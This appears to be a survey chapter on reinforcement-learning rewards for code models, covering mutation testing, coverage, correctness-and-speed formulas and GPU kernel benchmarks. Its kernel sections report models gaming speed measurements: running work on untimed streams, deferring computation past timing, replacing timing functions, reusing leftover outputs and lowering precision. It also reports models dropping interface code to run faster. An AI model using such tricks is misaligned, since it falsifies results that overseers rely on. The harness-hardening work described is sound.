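The surviving mutant in the last column differs from the original only for an ordinary parcel weighing exactly 10. Adding a test for that case kills the mutant, although the suite already had full coverage of every type.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop whose counter starts at zero, rises by one each time, and ends the loop when `index == 10`. Changing `==` to `>=` makes no difference. No general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants, for the same reason that none can decide program equivalence. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent, a suite that kills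 all the others scores 90%. This matters little within a GRPO group, since every suite in the group has the same maximum score, but it makes scores for different programs hard to compare.

The larger obstacle is the time it takes to run the tests. Scoring one training problem with 100 mutants and a group of eight test suites may take 800 suite runs. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) generated the mutants once per function and reused them, which cut the wait for a reward from about 110 seconds to about one second. Running and scoring tests still took around 60% of the training time.

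*RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to evaluate tests without running them. The model reads the program and a proposed test, then predicts whether the test will run, raise coverage and kill more mutants. Its average F1 score, an accuracy measure that is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.69. This approach saves time but loses the main advantage of a measured reward, because a model in training could learn to write tests that get good predictions without being useful.

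### The dispute over coverage and fault detection

Mutants also let researchers ask whether suites with higher coverage detect more faults. In 2014, two papers at the same conference gave opposite answers.

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. From each program's existing tests they drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on up to 3,000 tests, with 1,000 suites of each size and 31,000 in all. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the suites' ranking by coverage matched their ranking by the share of mutants they killed. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

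Across suites of all sizes, the correlation τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites both cover more code and kill more mutants, so the researchers then compared only suites of equal size, and the correlation always fell. It fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for Joda Time, a date library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

They also measured how thoroughly each suite tested the code it ran, by calculating the percentage of mutants in that code that it killed. Suppose suite A covers 50% of the mutants and kills 80% of those, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70% of those. B kills slightly more of all the mutants (42% against 40%), but A tests the code it runs more thoroughly. Among suites of equal size, this measure correlated only weakly with coverage. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even when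 suite size varied, because the suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code in which they killed few mutants.

Stricter kinds of coverage did not help. The study included a form of condition coverage similar to the one that US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software, and this ranked the suites almost exactly as line coverage did. One weakness is that the study treated every mutant the developers' full suite missed as equivalent to the original program, which excluded up to 35% of a program's mutants. Some of those were probably real faults that nobody had thought to test for.

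The opposing paper, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), compared suites from many different projects because developers usually have one suite to judge rather than many to choose from. It found that statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, predicted mutant kills better than branch or path coverage did. Adding suite size did not improve the prediction.

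Six years later, Holmes and Rahul Gopinath, the lead author of the opposing paper, joined six other researchers to resolve the contradiction. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that experiments should not hold suite size fixed. People don't set out to write a fixed number of tests, and neither they nor test generators produce suites by drawing tests at random from a pool. Fixing the size also removes much of the variation in coverage. If size completely determined coverage, all suites of one size would have the same coverage, and its correlation with fault detection could not be calculated. A weaker correlation at fixed size therefore does not show that coverage was irrelevant. Chen and colleagues recommend a regression that includes both size and coverage and estimates what each adds.

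Their statistical objection concerns studies of single real faults, which a suite either detects or misses. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between such a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score cannot reach 1. If $p$ is the probability that a suite detects the fault, the maximum is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}},$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The maximum is about 0.8 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.58 at $p = 0.9$. One fault in the Closure compiler shows the effect. Of the 6,068 available tests, 23 detect the fault, so a random tenth of the tests contains at least one of them 91% of the time. Even a perfect relationship between the score and detection would then give a correlation of only 0.56, which a reader could mistake for a moderate one.

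This ceiling undermines a 2018 finding by Papadakis and colleagues that mutation scores are only weakly linked to real faults when suite size is fixed. The ceiling does not apply directly to the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which compared rankings by the share of mutants killed, but the objections to fixing suite size apply to both studies.

The reply suggests that coverage is more informative than the 2014 result implied, but coverage is still not a safe reward. In ordinary projects, people usually write tests to check something, so coverage rises with the number of checks. Rewarding a model for coverage gives it no incentive to add checks as well. Even without such training, the opposing paper found a weaker link for automatically generated suites than for developers' own, according to Inozemtseva and Holmes.

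Mutation score has better support as a proxy for detecting real faults. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs and found that killing mutants correlated with detecting those faults, independently of coverage.

### Tests written to kill mutants

Language models readily write tests with high coverage but low mutation scores. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a suite with 100% line and branch coverage that killed only 4% of the mutants. In another example, a mutant of a date-checking function wrongly rejects the first day of certain months. The model's tests typically tried day 0 and days well inside the month, but not day 1.

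MutGen prompts a language model with the mutants that the existing tests missed, so that it can write tests to kill them. The table gives results for 100 Java solutions to medium and hard programming problems. EvoSuite is an older tool that uses search to generate tests with high coverage.

| Tests written by | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 99.0% | 98.9% | 58.9% |
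| Llama 3.3, ordinary prompt | 96.3% | 92.7% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.3 with MutGen | 98.4% | 94.8% | 89.1% |

EvoSuite had the highest coverage and the lowest mutation score. The gap would be smaller on a random sample, because this sample excludes functions for which both EvoSuite and MutGen killed every mutant. MutGen's mutation score rose to 94.7% after four rounds. On a separate set of simpler problems, it did worst on mutants that remove a call to a method with no return value, killing only 18 of 26. Such methods act through side effects, which tests easily miss.

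When a new test fails on the original program, MutGen prompts the model to change the test's expected value to what the program returned. This suits code optimisation but not finding bugs in the original program, because a wrong output becomes the expected one.

Tests that kill mutants may not add coverage. Bruches and colleagues cite a system at Meta that wrote tests to kill mutants. Engineers accepted more than 70% of the tests it proposed. Many of the accepted tests reached no new lines, so they would have earned zero reward under a scheme that rewards added coverage.

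### Training on mutation scores

Rewarding a model for the mutation score of its whole test suite gives it no reason to stop writing tests, because an extra test is never penalised and might kill another mutant by chance. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even a model not trained with this reward wrote many redundant tests. When it was asked for 20 tests per function, the first five typically accounted for over 85% of the score.

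MIST-RL therefore rewards each test for what it adds. If $M_t$ is the set of mutants that test $t$ kills and $H_{t-1}$ is the set that earlier tests have killed, the test's contribution is

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{m \in M_t \setminus H_{t-1}} w_m,$$

where $w_m$ is a weight that is larger for mutants in complex code. Suppose all weights are 1. If the first test kills mutants 1 to 6 and the next kills 4 to 7, they contribute 6 and 1. A third test that kills only mutants 1 to 3 contributes nothing and receives a penalty, which grows the later the test comes in the suite. A test that fails to run receives a larger penalty and ends the suite. There is also a bonus for specific assertions, with a cap so that piling up assertions does not pay.

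Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train CodeRM-8B, a model already specialised in writing tests. On HumanEval+, EvalPlus's enlarged version of HumanEval, the model's mutation score rose from 45.5% to 74.0%, while the average suite shrank from 7.6 tests to 6.1. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the score stayed high but suites grew to 14.2 tests. When the reward didn't account for which mutants earlier tests had killed, the score was 65.1%.

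A large rise in mutation score made only a small difference to how well the tests identified correct programs, which is what a correctness gate has to do. Using MIST-RL's tests to choose among ten candidate solutions gave a correct program for 48.8% of 164 problems, compared with 45.7% using CodeRM-8B's tests and about 22.5% choosing at random. The improvement over CodeRM-8B amounts to five problems, and it shrank to two when there were 20 candidates.

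Huang and colleagues' system, Ockhamareto, writes the whole suite in one answer. Its basic reward is

$$q = 0.2 \times (\text{share of tests that pass on the reference}) + 0.8 \times (\text{mutation score}).$$

The system gives coverage no weight, because a model could raise it with assertions that check only that a function returned something. It then adds a bonus for short suites, but a suite is eligible only if no other suite in its group of eight beats it. One suite beats another if it is at least as good on both $q$ and number of tests, and better on one of them. For example, a suite with $q = 0.6$ and three tests beats one with $q = 0.6$ and five tests, so the longer one gets no bonus. A suite with $q = 0.7$ and six tests remains eligible because no shorter suite matches its $q$.

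A fixed penalty per test would require deciding in advance how many mutants a test must kill to be worth keeping, but the right number of tests varies too much between functions to set one threshold. In a sample of 100 functions, the median function needed three tests before further tests added little, and the range was one to fourteen. Neither a function's length nor the complexity of its branching predicted this number.

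Ockhamareto also credits each test separately, because basic GRPO reinforces every token of an answer equally. Suppose an answer contains three tests, which are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants respectively. Their shares are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, with an average of 0.14. The system subtracts the average from each share and halves the result, then adds this to the advantage of every token in that test. The adjustments are therefore +0.13, -0.06 and -0.07. The system could apply this method to only 68% of answers during training, and the rest received ordinary GRPO advantages.

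One study compared several ways of training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,126 Python functions. Only the first five tests of each suite count towards the scores.

| Training | Mutation score | Tests counted | Tests that pass on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 2.53 | 27.6% |
| Basic reward $q$ only | 18.9% | 3.43 | 42.0% |
| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 4.67 | 72.7% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 2.60 | 68.8% |

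With only the basic reward, the suites grew by about a third for a gain of 4.4 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to redundant tests, but training may instead have made more suites run. The untrained model wrote around 12 to 16 tests per function, so its average of 2.53 among the first five probably means that many suites failed to run and counted as empty. On the four other sets of problems, the same reward did not make suites longer. MIST-RL's increase from 6.1 tests to 14.2 is clearer evidence that a model needs some incentive to stop adding tests.

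Both additions in Ockhamareto raised the mutation score, which fell to 40.0% without the bonus for short suites and to 41.2% without separate credit for each test. Doubling the bonus made suites even shorter but lowered the score to 47.2%. Ockhamareto's tests also caught more faults made by people, rejecting 44.6% of incorrect human submissions to programming-contest problems, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL's. However, nearly a third of its tests on the 2,126 functions failed on the reference program, and a correctness gate would have to discard those before using the rest.

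### Behaviour that neither score shows

A single coverage percentage doesn't show which behaviour the tests leave unchecked. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 14,320 test files that four language models had written for 895 complex Java functions. About 72% of the files were usable. Another 623 contained an assertion that contradicted the original function, and a coverage tool can still count the lines that ran before such a test failed.

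The researchers listed the unusual values that each function's inputs could take and checked whether the tests included them. The tests included both values of true-or-false inputs about 93% of the time, but empty inputs in 38.8% of cases, null (Java's marker for a missing object) in 34.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. Tests can easily cover every branch and still omit such values. If a function starts by checking whether its input is null or empty, one empty string and one ordinary string cover both branches without testing null.

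Error handling was even less well tested. The researchers emptied each `catch` block, the code that runs after an error, and checked whether any test assertion failed as a result. The detection score was only 10%. PIT, a standard mutation tool, gave a kill rate of 44.5% for `catch` blocks, but it had produced mutants for fewer than half of them. PIT also counts a mutant as killed when a test crashes for an unrelated reason, which Shi and colleagues did not. It produced mutants for just 1.4% of statements that deliberately raise an error. The researchers removed those statements directly, and the tests detected the removal 47.5% of the time. A program can therefore have a high mutation score even if its error handling is untested, because PIT plants few faults there.

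Assertions were also often too coarse. When the researchers replaced a returned object with one of the same type containing default values, the tests detected the change in 53 of 163 cases. Many tests evidently checked that the function had returned an object without checking its contents.

Prompting narrowed some of these gaps. Asking GPT-5.4 to plan its tests before writing them raised its use of null inputs from 33% to 66%. Also showing it the surviving mutants raised this only slightly further, to 69%, but increased its use of negative numbers from 43% to 62%. Its score for `catch` blocks stayed below 20% with every method.

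These figures count behaviour the tests left unchecked, not faults they missed. Some of the omissions may be harmless. For example, the documentation for a function that takes an object may forbid null, and testing a forbidden input doesn't show whether the function works when used correctly. The analysis also could not determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs in the tests, so the models may have tried unusual values somewhat more often than the percentages suggest.

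## Combining correctness and speed into one reward

The harness records at least whether each candidate program's outputs were correct and how long it ran, but GRPO needs a single number. Whoever writes the reward formula has to decide how much reward to give a correct but slow program, and whether to give any to a fast but wrong one.

### Four formulas and four programs

Let $c$ be 1 if a candidate passes the correctness tests and 0 if it fails, and let $g$ be 1 if it is fast enough and 0 if it is not. Most published rewards resemble one of these:

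$$R_{\text{speed}} = g, \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = wc + (1-w)g,$$

$$R_{\text{gate}} = c\,\big(b + (1-b)g\big), \qquad R_{\text{both}} = cg.$$

The weight $w$ sets the share of the reward that depends on correctness, and $b$ is the reward for a program that is correct but slow. In the first three formulas, $g$ can also be a graded speed score between 0 and 1. With $w$ and $b$ both at 0.5, the four possible kinds of candidate earn the following:

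| Candidate | Speed only | Weighted sum | Correctness gate, then speed | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow and right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast and right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only speed counts, a program that prints 0 and stops gets the same reward as a fast correct one, and it is much easier to write. The weighted sum gives a fast wrong program the same reward as a slow correct one. Raising $w$ to 0.7 breaks that tie, but a fast wrong program still gets a higher reward than a slow wrong one. On a problem the model cannot solve, it can score above the group's average only by writing a wrong program that runs faster than the others.

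The last two formulas differ when no program in the group is both correct and fast. Suppose a group contains one program that is correct but slow, one that is fast but wrong, and one that is slow and wrong. The gate reinforces only the correct program. The formula that requires both gives all three a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. The weighted sum reinforces the correct program and the fast wrong one equally.

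Giving no reward to a slow correct program makes sense when the model is rewriting existing code, because the owner can keep the original. *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives a candidate 0 if it is wrong or no faster, and 1 to 4 for increasingly large speedups. The score guides a search by a model whose weights stay fixed, so the results do not show what effect it would have in training. Giving slow correct programs no reward also worked well in the experiments below, where models write programs from scratch, although it looks wasteful there because a slow correct program is still useful.

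### Where the speed requirement enters

Chambon and colleagues trained models to solve each competition problem in one attempt, without an existing program to improve. Using the slower tests and separate timing machines described in "Measuring execution time", they compared three points at which a reward can take speed into account.

The harness can filter the tests before running a candidate. One version keeps only tests that human solutions finish in under two seconds on average, applies one time limit to all of them, and accepts a candidate if at most 10% of the tests time out.

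The harness can run the candidate on the full set of tests with a time limit on each. The limit may be the same for every test or based on human solutions. For example, the harness can take the best 80% of human solutions and set each test's limit to the slowest time among them on that test.

After the run, the harness can rank the candidate's recorded times against those of human-written programs. Suppose a candidate is at the 20th, 40th and 30th percentiles on three tests, where 0 is fastest. Its average percentile is 30, so a reward with a threshold of 30 accepts it if its outputs are also correct.

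To compare the trained models, the researchers then ranked each program's average on a leaderboard of the human solutions' averages. Few people are fast on every test, so a program with an average of 30 may rank well inside the fastest 30% of this leaderboard. Their measure, $p_\tau$, is the share of single attempts that are correct and in the fastest $\tau$% of the leaderboard. So $p_{100}$ measures only correctness, while $p_{50}$ also requires a program to be in the faster half.

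Most of the experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Each run made 10,000 updates on about 1,000 problems, with 16 answers per problem, and occupied 64 GPUs for about a day. To avoid full runs with unpromising rewards, the researchers first used each reward to score existing human solutions. Rewards that ranked faster solutions higher in this test tended to train better models (a rank correlation of 0.79 with the share of solutions in the fastest 30%).

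The table gives results on 302 test problems. "Standard training" rewards correct outputs on the original tests. The raw-duration reward gives correct programs a higher reward the shorter their average running time.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct ($p_{100}$) | And in the faster half ($p_{50}$) | And in the fastest 30% ($p_{30}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
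| Correctness only, with the new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Raw duration, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Raw duration, new tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Choosing tests under 2 seconds | 46.9% | 29.2% | 17.4% |
| Time limit of 0.5 seconds | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
| Ranking, average percentile of 30 or better | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Ranking gave the best result, raising the share of answers that were both correct and in the faster half from 18.0% to 31.3%. Better tests alone account for 2.6 points of that 13.3-point gain. The raw-duration reward barely improved on better tests alone, and correctness fell.

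A speed requirement can work at any of the three points, but it has to be neither too loose nor too strict. Relaxing the fixed time limit from 0.5 to 2 seconds lowered the share in the faster half from 29.4% to 22.1%. Deriving the limit from the best 20% of human solutions instead of the best 80% lowered correctness from 45.0% to 39.2%.

One kind of time limit, set separately for each test at a chosen percentile of the human times, failed at every setting the researchers tried. The fastest times on different tests may come from different algorithms, so there may be no single program that meets all the limits. After 5,000 updates, correctness was 31.0% with limits at the 30th percentile, compared with 40.9% for the best ranking reward.

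### Comparing the reward formulas

The researchers then kept the ranking method and changed the formula. They repeated the main comparisons on CWM 32B, a larger code model from Meta.

| Reward | Qwen 7B: correct | Qwen 7B: and in the faster half | CWM 32B: correct | CWM 32B: and in the faster half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required, pass/fail | 46.2% | 31.3% | 70.2% | 50.4% |
| Gate, then pass/fail speed | 47.6% | 29.8% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
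| Gate, then speed in a few steps | 47.1% | 27.5% | 70.1% | 46.6% |
| Gate, then continuous speed | 47.6% | 24.3% | not run | not run |
| Weighted sum of two pass/fail results | 35.8% | 25.4% | 68.3% | 49.9% |
| Correctness and speed as separate tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% | not run | not run |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run | not run |

Training for speed alone left the model unable to solve any problems. The weighted sum lowered Qwen's correctness by about ten points. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to partial rewards for fast but wrong programs. Repeated runs suggest that a difference of about two points between single runs of the 7B model could be chance. The two pass/fail versions at the top are therefore too close to rank, but the losses from the weighted sum and the continuous score are much larger.

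The weighted sum nearly tied with the best reward on CWM, probably because CWM solves more problems. Suppose 1 of 16 answers is fast and right, 5 are fast and wrong, and 10 are slow and wrong. With equal weights, the average reward is 0.22, and the fast wrong answers, at 0.5, are well above it. If instead 5 are fast and right, 6 slow and right, 2 fast and wrong, and 3 slow and wrong, the average is 0.56, so the fast wrong answers fall below it and training discourages them.

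The pass/fail reward beat the continuous one, even though the continuous one distinguishes more finely between programs. The researchers attribute this to noise. A program's measured percentile varies by about 3 points between runs. With a threshold of 30, a program whose true percentile is 40 almost never passes by luck, while one at 33 passes about one time in six. Noise therefore affects the pass/fail reward only for programs near the threshold, but it affects the continuous reward for every program.

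The size of the incentive probably matters too. In the continuous version, a wrong program earned −1 and a correct one between 0 and 1. Improving from the 45th percentile to the 25th added only about 0.2 to the reward, while becoming correct added at least 1. Under the pass/fail reward, the same improvement raised the reward from −1 to 1. When the researchers narrowed the range for correct programs to between 0.5 and 1, the share in the faster half fell further, from 24.3% to 21.4%. Narrowing the range shrinks the effect of both noise and real speed differences on the reward, so noise alone does not easily explain that fall.

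### Groups without a signal, and groups with only noise

A pass/fail reward teaches nothing when all the answers in a group get the same result. If each of 16 answers passes independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}.$$

If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, about 3% of groups give no signal. If only one in ten correct answers is fast enough, requiring both correctness and speed reduces $p$ to 2% and raises that share to 72%. Early in training, 40% to 50% of the 7B model's groups gave no signal under the pass/fail speed rewards.

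On easy problems, by contrast, adding a speed requirement makes more groups informative. If the model is right 99% of the time, 85% of groups contain only correct answers, and the model learns nothing from those groups under a correctness reward. If half of the correct answers are also fast enough, almost every group becomes informative. This happened with CWM, where the best speed reward produced about a tenth fewer wasted batches than standard training. For the 7B model, however, the wasted share rose from 25% to 32%.

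Timing noise can also give equally fast programs different scores, and basic GRPO magnifies these differences by dividing by each group's standard deviation (see "Scoring a code change automatically"). Suppose one group's continuous speed scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 from noise alone, while another group's have a standard deviation of 0.3 from real differences in speed. The division gives both groups equal influence, whereas the noisy group would otherwise have a tenth as much as the other.

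Pass/fail rewards have a similar problem. If one program in a group of 16 passes the speed threshold by luck, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it 3.9 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. Without that division, it gets 1.9 times the advantage.

Besides leaving out the division, Chambon and colleagues averaged over larger batches, which raised the share in the faster half by up to 35% in relative terms. Some versions of GRPO also divide each answer's update by its number of tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. The researchers divided by a fixed number instead, to keep the model from producing long, unsuccessful reasoning.

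### Larger models and unfamiliar problems

The gains in speed carried over to both 32B models. In the table, "speed reward" means the best pass/fail ranking reward from the 7B experiments.

| Model | Training | Correct | And in the faster half | And in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Standard | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| | Correctness only, with the new tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
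| | Speed reward | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| CWM 32B | Standard | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
| | Correctness only, with the new tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| | Speed reward | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |

Training for correctness alone did little to improve speed. Between the 1,000th and 10,000th updates, standard training raised Qwen 32B's correctness from 49.2% to 54.8%, but the share in the faster half fell from 22.2% to 21.1%.

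The paper describes correctness as preserved, which is true compared with standard training. But compared with training on the same new tests, the speed reward lowered Qwen 32B's correctness by 4.3 points. A gate followed by a stepped speed score kept correctness at 59.6%, with 36.3% in the faster half. For this model, choosing between the two formulas means trading correctness against speed.

The researchers also tried the models on LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems. Its tests are too short for reliable percentiles, so they compared each model with its standard-trained version. They sampled 20 answers from each, took the passing answer of median speed, and counted how often the new model's answer was faster, ignoring ties.

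| Model | Correct, standard training | Correct, speed reward | Speed wins, new tests only | Speed wins, speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.2% | 40.6% | 62.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 52.7% | 49.1% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| CWM 32B | 56.4% | 53.9% | 69.3% | 82.9% |

Nearly all of Qwen 32B's advantage came from the better tests, while the speed reward clearly added to CWM's advantage. All three models lost some correctness, and CWM lost most on hard problems, where its success rate fell from 29.8% to 25.8%. With ten attempts per problem, CWM's overall success rate hardly changed (66.3% against 65.6%), so it could still solve most of the same problems, but less reliably.

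Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found a similar trade-off on hard problems. They trained separate models with pass/fail rewards that differed only in the size of the largest test input. Larger inputs made the reward stricter, because slow programs that pass on small inputs can fail on large ones. Models trained with stricter rewards wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers, and the share of problems solved barely changed. For a 7B model, the trade-off already appeared on medium-difficulty problems, which suggests that it arises when a problem is near the limit of what the model can do.

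A program that runs out of time may also contain a mistake, so the researchers reran these programs with 100 times the original time limit. Between 16% and 40% of them then passed every test. A language model judged the programs that still ran out of time, and people reviewed the cases where its repeated verdicts disagreed. The trade-off remained after these corrections.

Zheng and colleagues also found a way to adjust this trade-off without more training. They took the difference between the weights of a strictly trained model and a loosely trained one, and added it to the strict model. On 141 problems that both the strict and adjusted models solved, the adjusted model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average. Adding more of this difference eventually produced answers that the harness could not parse.

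### Afterburner

The experiments of Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, are closer to ordinary code optimisation. Their model receives a program with its measured time and memory use, writes an improved version, and repeats this for several rounds. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\tanh\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{in}} - T_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{in}}}\right),$$

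where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the running times before and after the rewrite. They also trained for lower memory use, and for a measure that combines the two. The function tanh flattens large values. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a correctly laid-out answer. $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 0.5 if a working program still works, 1 if the rewrite repairs a broken one, and negative if the rewrite fails.

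This looks like a weighted sum, but the speed term is zero whenever the new program fails its tests. It therefore works as a correctness gate. For a working program that takes 10 seconds, the rewards are:

| Rewrite | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, 20 seconds | 0.22 |
| Correct, 10 seconds | 0.45 |
| Correct, 5 seconds | 0.59 |
| Correct, 1 second | 0.66 |
| Correct, 0.1 seconds | 0.68 |
| Wrong, any speed | −0.30 |

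A correct rewrite always beats a wrong one, but a 100-fold speedup earns hardly more than a tenfold one.

After ten rounds of rewriting, the trained model solved 61.7% of 300 test problems, compared with 28.0% for the untrained model. Its average score for speed relative to human solutions was 45.2 out of 100, up from 12.4 before training. A version that learned by imitating pairs of slow and fast programs solved 48.7% of the problems and scored 26.8 for speed.

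The spread of speeds also grew. After eight rounds, 8.00% of the trained model's answers were faster than every human solution, up from 0.67%. But 7.33% were slower than every human solution, up from 0.33% (22 problems instead of one). Chambon and colleagues cite the rise in slower answers as a weakness of the method.

Part of the increase arose because the untrained model failed on 72% of the problems, and a failed program cannot count as slow. Even among programs that passed, the slow share rose from about 1% to 12%. Stronger models did not show the same pattern. DeepSeek V3 failed on 13.67% of problems, and 0.67% of its answers were slower than every human solution. Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to wider exploration. The reward may also have contributed, because repairing a broken program adds 0.7 to the reward before speed is counted, so even a slow brute-force repair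 scores highly.

Afterburner argues that moderate timing noise helps GRPO because it keeps the rewards in a group from becoming identical. The noise does prevent ties, but it gives the model no information about which program is better, and Afterburner still divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the noise.

### How far the results reach

The strict percentile scores depend heavily on how researchers calibrate the timings. Chambon and colleagues kept CWM's programs and recorded times fixed and shortened the human times by about 15 milliseconds. The share in the fastest 10% fell from 38.8% to 1.2% for the standard-trained model and from 57.8% to 4.2% for a model trained with a speed reward. Many tests last only about a tenth of a second, so a small shift can move a program past many human solutions. The speed-trained model stayed ahead, which makes the comparison between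 the two models more reliable than either percentage.

Each competition problem also comes with dozens of independent human solutions, which most software lacks. A reward based on ranking needs them. The half-second limit did almost as well without using human times in its formula, but someone still has to find the right limit for each kind of task, and the researchers had already used human times to select problems on which speed varied.

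These experiments also do not show which formula is best for rewriting existing code, because Chambon's models wrote short Python programs from scratch and Afterburner tested only one formula. GPU kernel tasks do start from a reference program (see "GPU kernels as a test of speed rewards").

Even on contest problems, the fastest human solution beat the best of the trained CWM's 20 answers in 67% of cases where their speeds differed.

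To make programs faster, the models tended to leave out class wrappers and other parts of a program's interface. These parts added to the running time, and the tests did not require them because they checked only printed output. In a larger project, other code may call these parts and would break without them.

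## GPU kernels as a test of speed rewards

A GPU, or graphics processor, carries out thousands of small calculations at once and does most of the computation in training and running AI models. Each program that it runs in parallel is called a kernel. Fast kernels save money and electricity, but few programmers can write them. Researchers who reward kernels for speed have had to correct nearly every part of the measurement, even though kernels seem well suited to such a reward. Each task comes with a reference program, correctness is quick to test, and the owner pays for running time.

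### The KernelBench task

Many studies in this field use KernelBench, a benchmark that a group at Stanford released in 2025. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe its 250 problems: 100 single operations such as multiplying two matrices, 100 chains of several operations, and 50 complete neural networks. Each problem is a short program in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks that calls ready-made kernels, some of them from NVIDIA's highly tuned libraries. Scoring takes three steps:

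1. The model reads the PyTorch program, including the code that generates its test inputs, and writes a replacement with its own kernels, usually in NVIDIA's language, CUDA.
2. The harness runs both programs on random inputs and checks that the outputs match within a tolerance.
3. If they match, the harness times both programs and calculates the speedup.

Real speedups often come from fusion, or doing several operations in one kernel. One task applies the GELU formula to every number in an array. The PyTorch version runs seven kernels in turn, each of which reads an array from the GPU's main memory and writes a new one. GPT-5.5 wrote a single kernel that reads each number once, does all the arithmetic and writes the result, which cuts roughly fourteen passes over memory to two. This kernel ran 8.5 times as fast as the PyTorch version and used about half the memory.

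### Work outside the timed interval

A harness has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock (see "Measuring execution time"). The GPU queues its work in streams, and KernelBench's timer waited only for the main one. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the measured speedup as its reward, and it learned to put work on other streams. They found this in 82 of its 250 kernels. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream.

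GitHub users found a related fault in the same project. Some candidates returned an object that resembled an array but held no results. The object did the calculation only when the harness compared it with the reference's output, after timing had ended. The corrected harness checks that the result is an ordinary array stored in the GPU's memory before accepting the time.

A candidate can also interfere with how its speed is timed. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. Some of the agents' code replaced the harness's timing functions with versions that reported shorter times. The researchers now run each candidate in a separate process and check that it has not changed those functions.

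### Answers left over from another run

KernelBench originally ran the reference program first and then the candidate. The candidate could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the reference's correct answers still in it. A kernel that calculated only half of its output would then pass, because the other half was already right. This can happen by accident, without any code that looks for old answers. *Kevin* fixed the problem by running the candidate first.

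Other candidates stored a result and returned it when an input appeared at the same memory address again. This greatly reduces the measured time, because a timing harness runs the same calculation dozens of times. Lin and colleagues therefore give the candidate a fresh copy of its inputs at a new address for each timed run, and check its outputs on several sets of random numbers. They also clear the GPU's cache between runs, so that a kernel doesn't run faster just because its data is still cached.

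Many KernelBench inputs were so small that starting the kernel took up much of the measured time. *Kevin* enlarged those inputs and made sure that each test problem it created ran for more than 0.1 milliseconds.

### Lower numerical precision

Storing a number in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the amount of data to move and allows faster arithmetic. A candidate can do its calculations in 16 bits and convert the result back to 32, and a loose tolerance will accept the less accurate answer. This was the most common reason for rejection in SOL-ExecBench:

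| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Changed the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work on a stream that the timer did not watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored answers | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |
| Total | 589 | 14.5% |

The harness's automatic checks and a language model that read the code produced these figures, so they omit any exploit that both missed.

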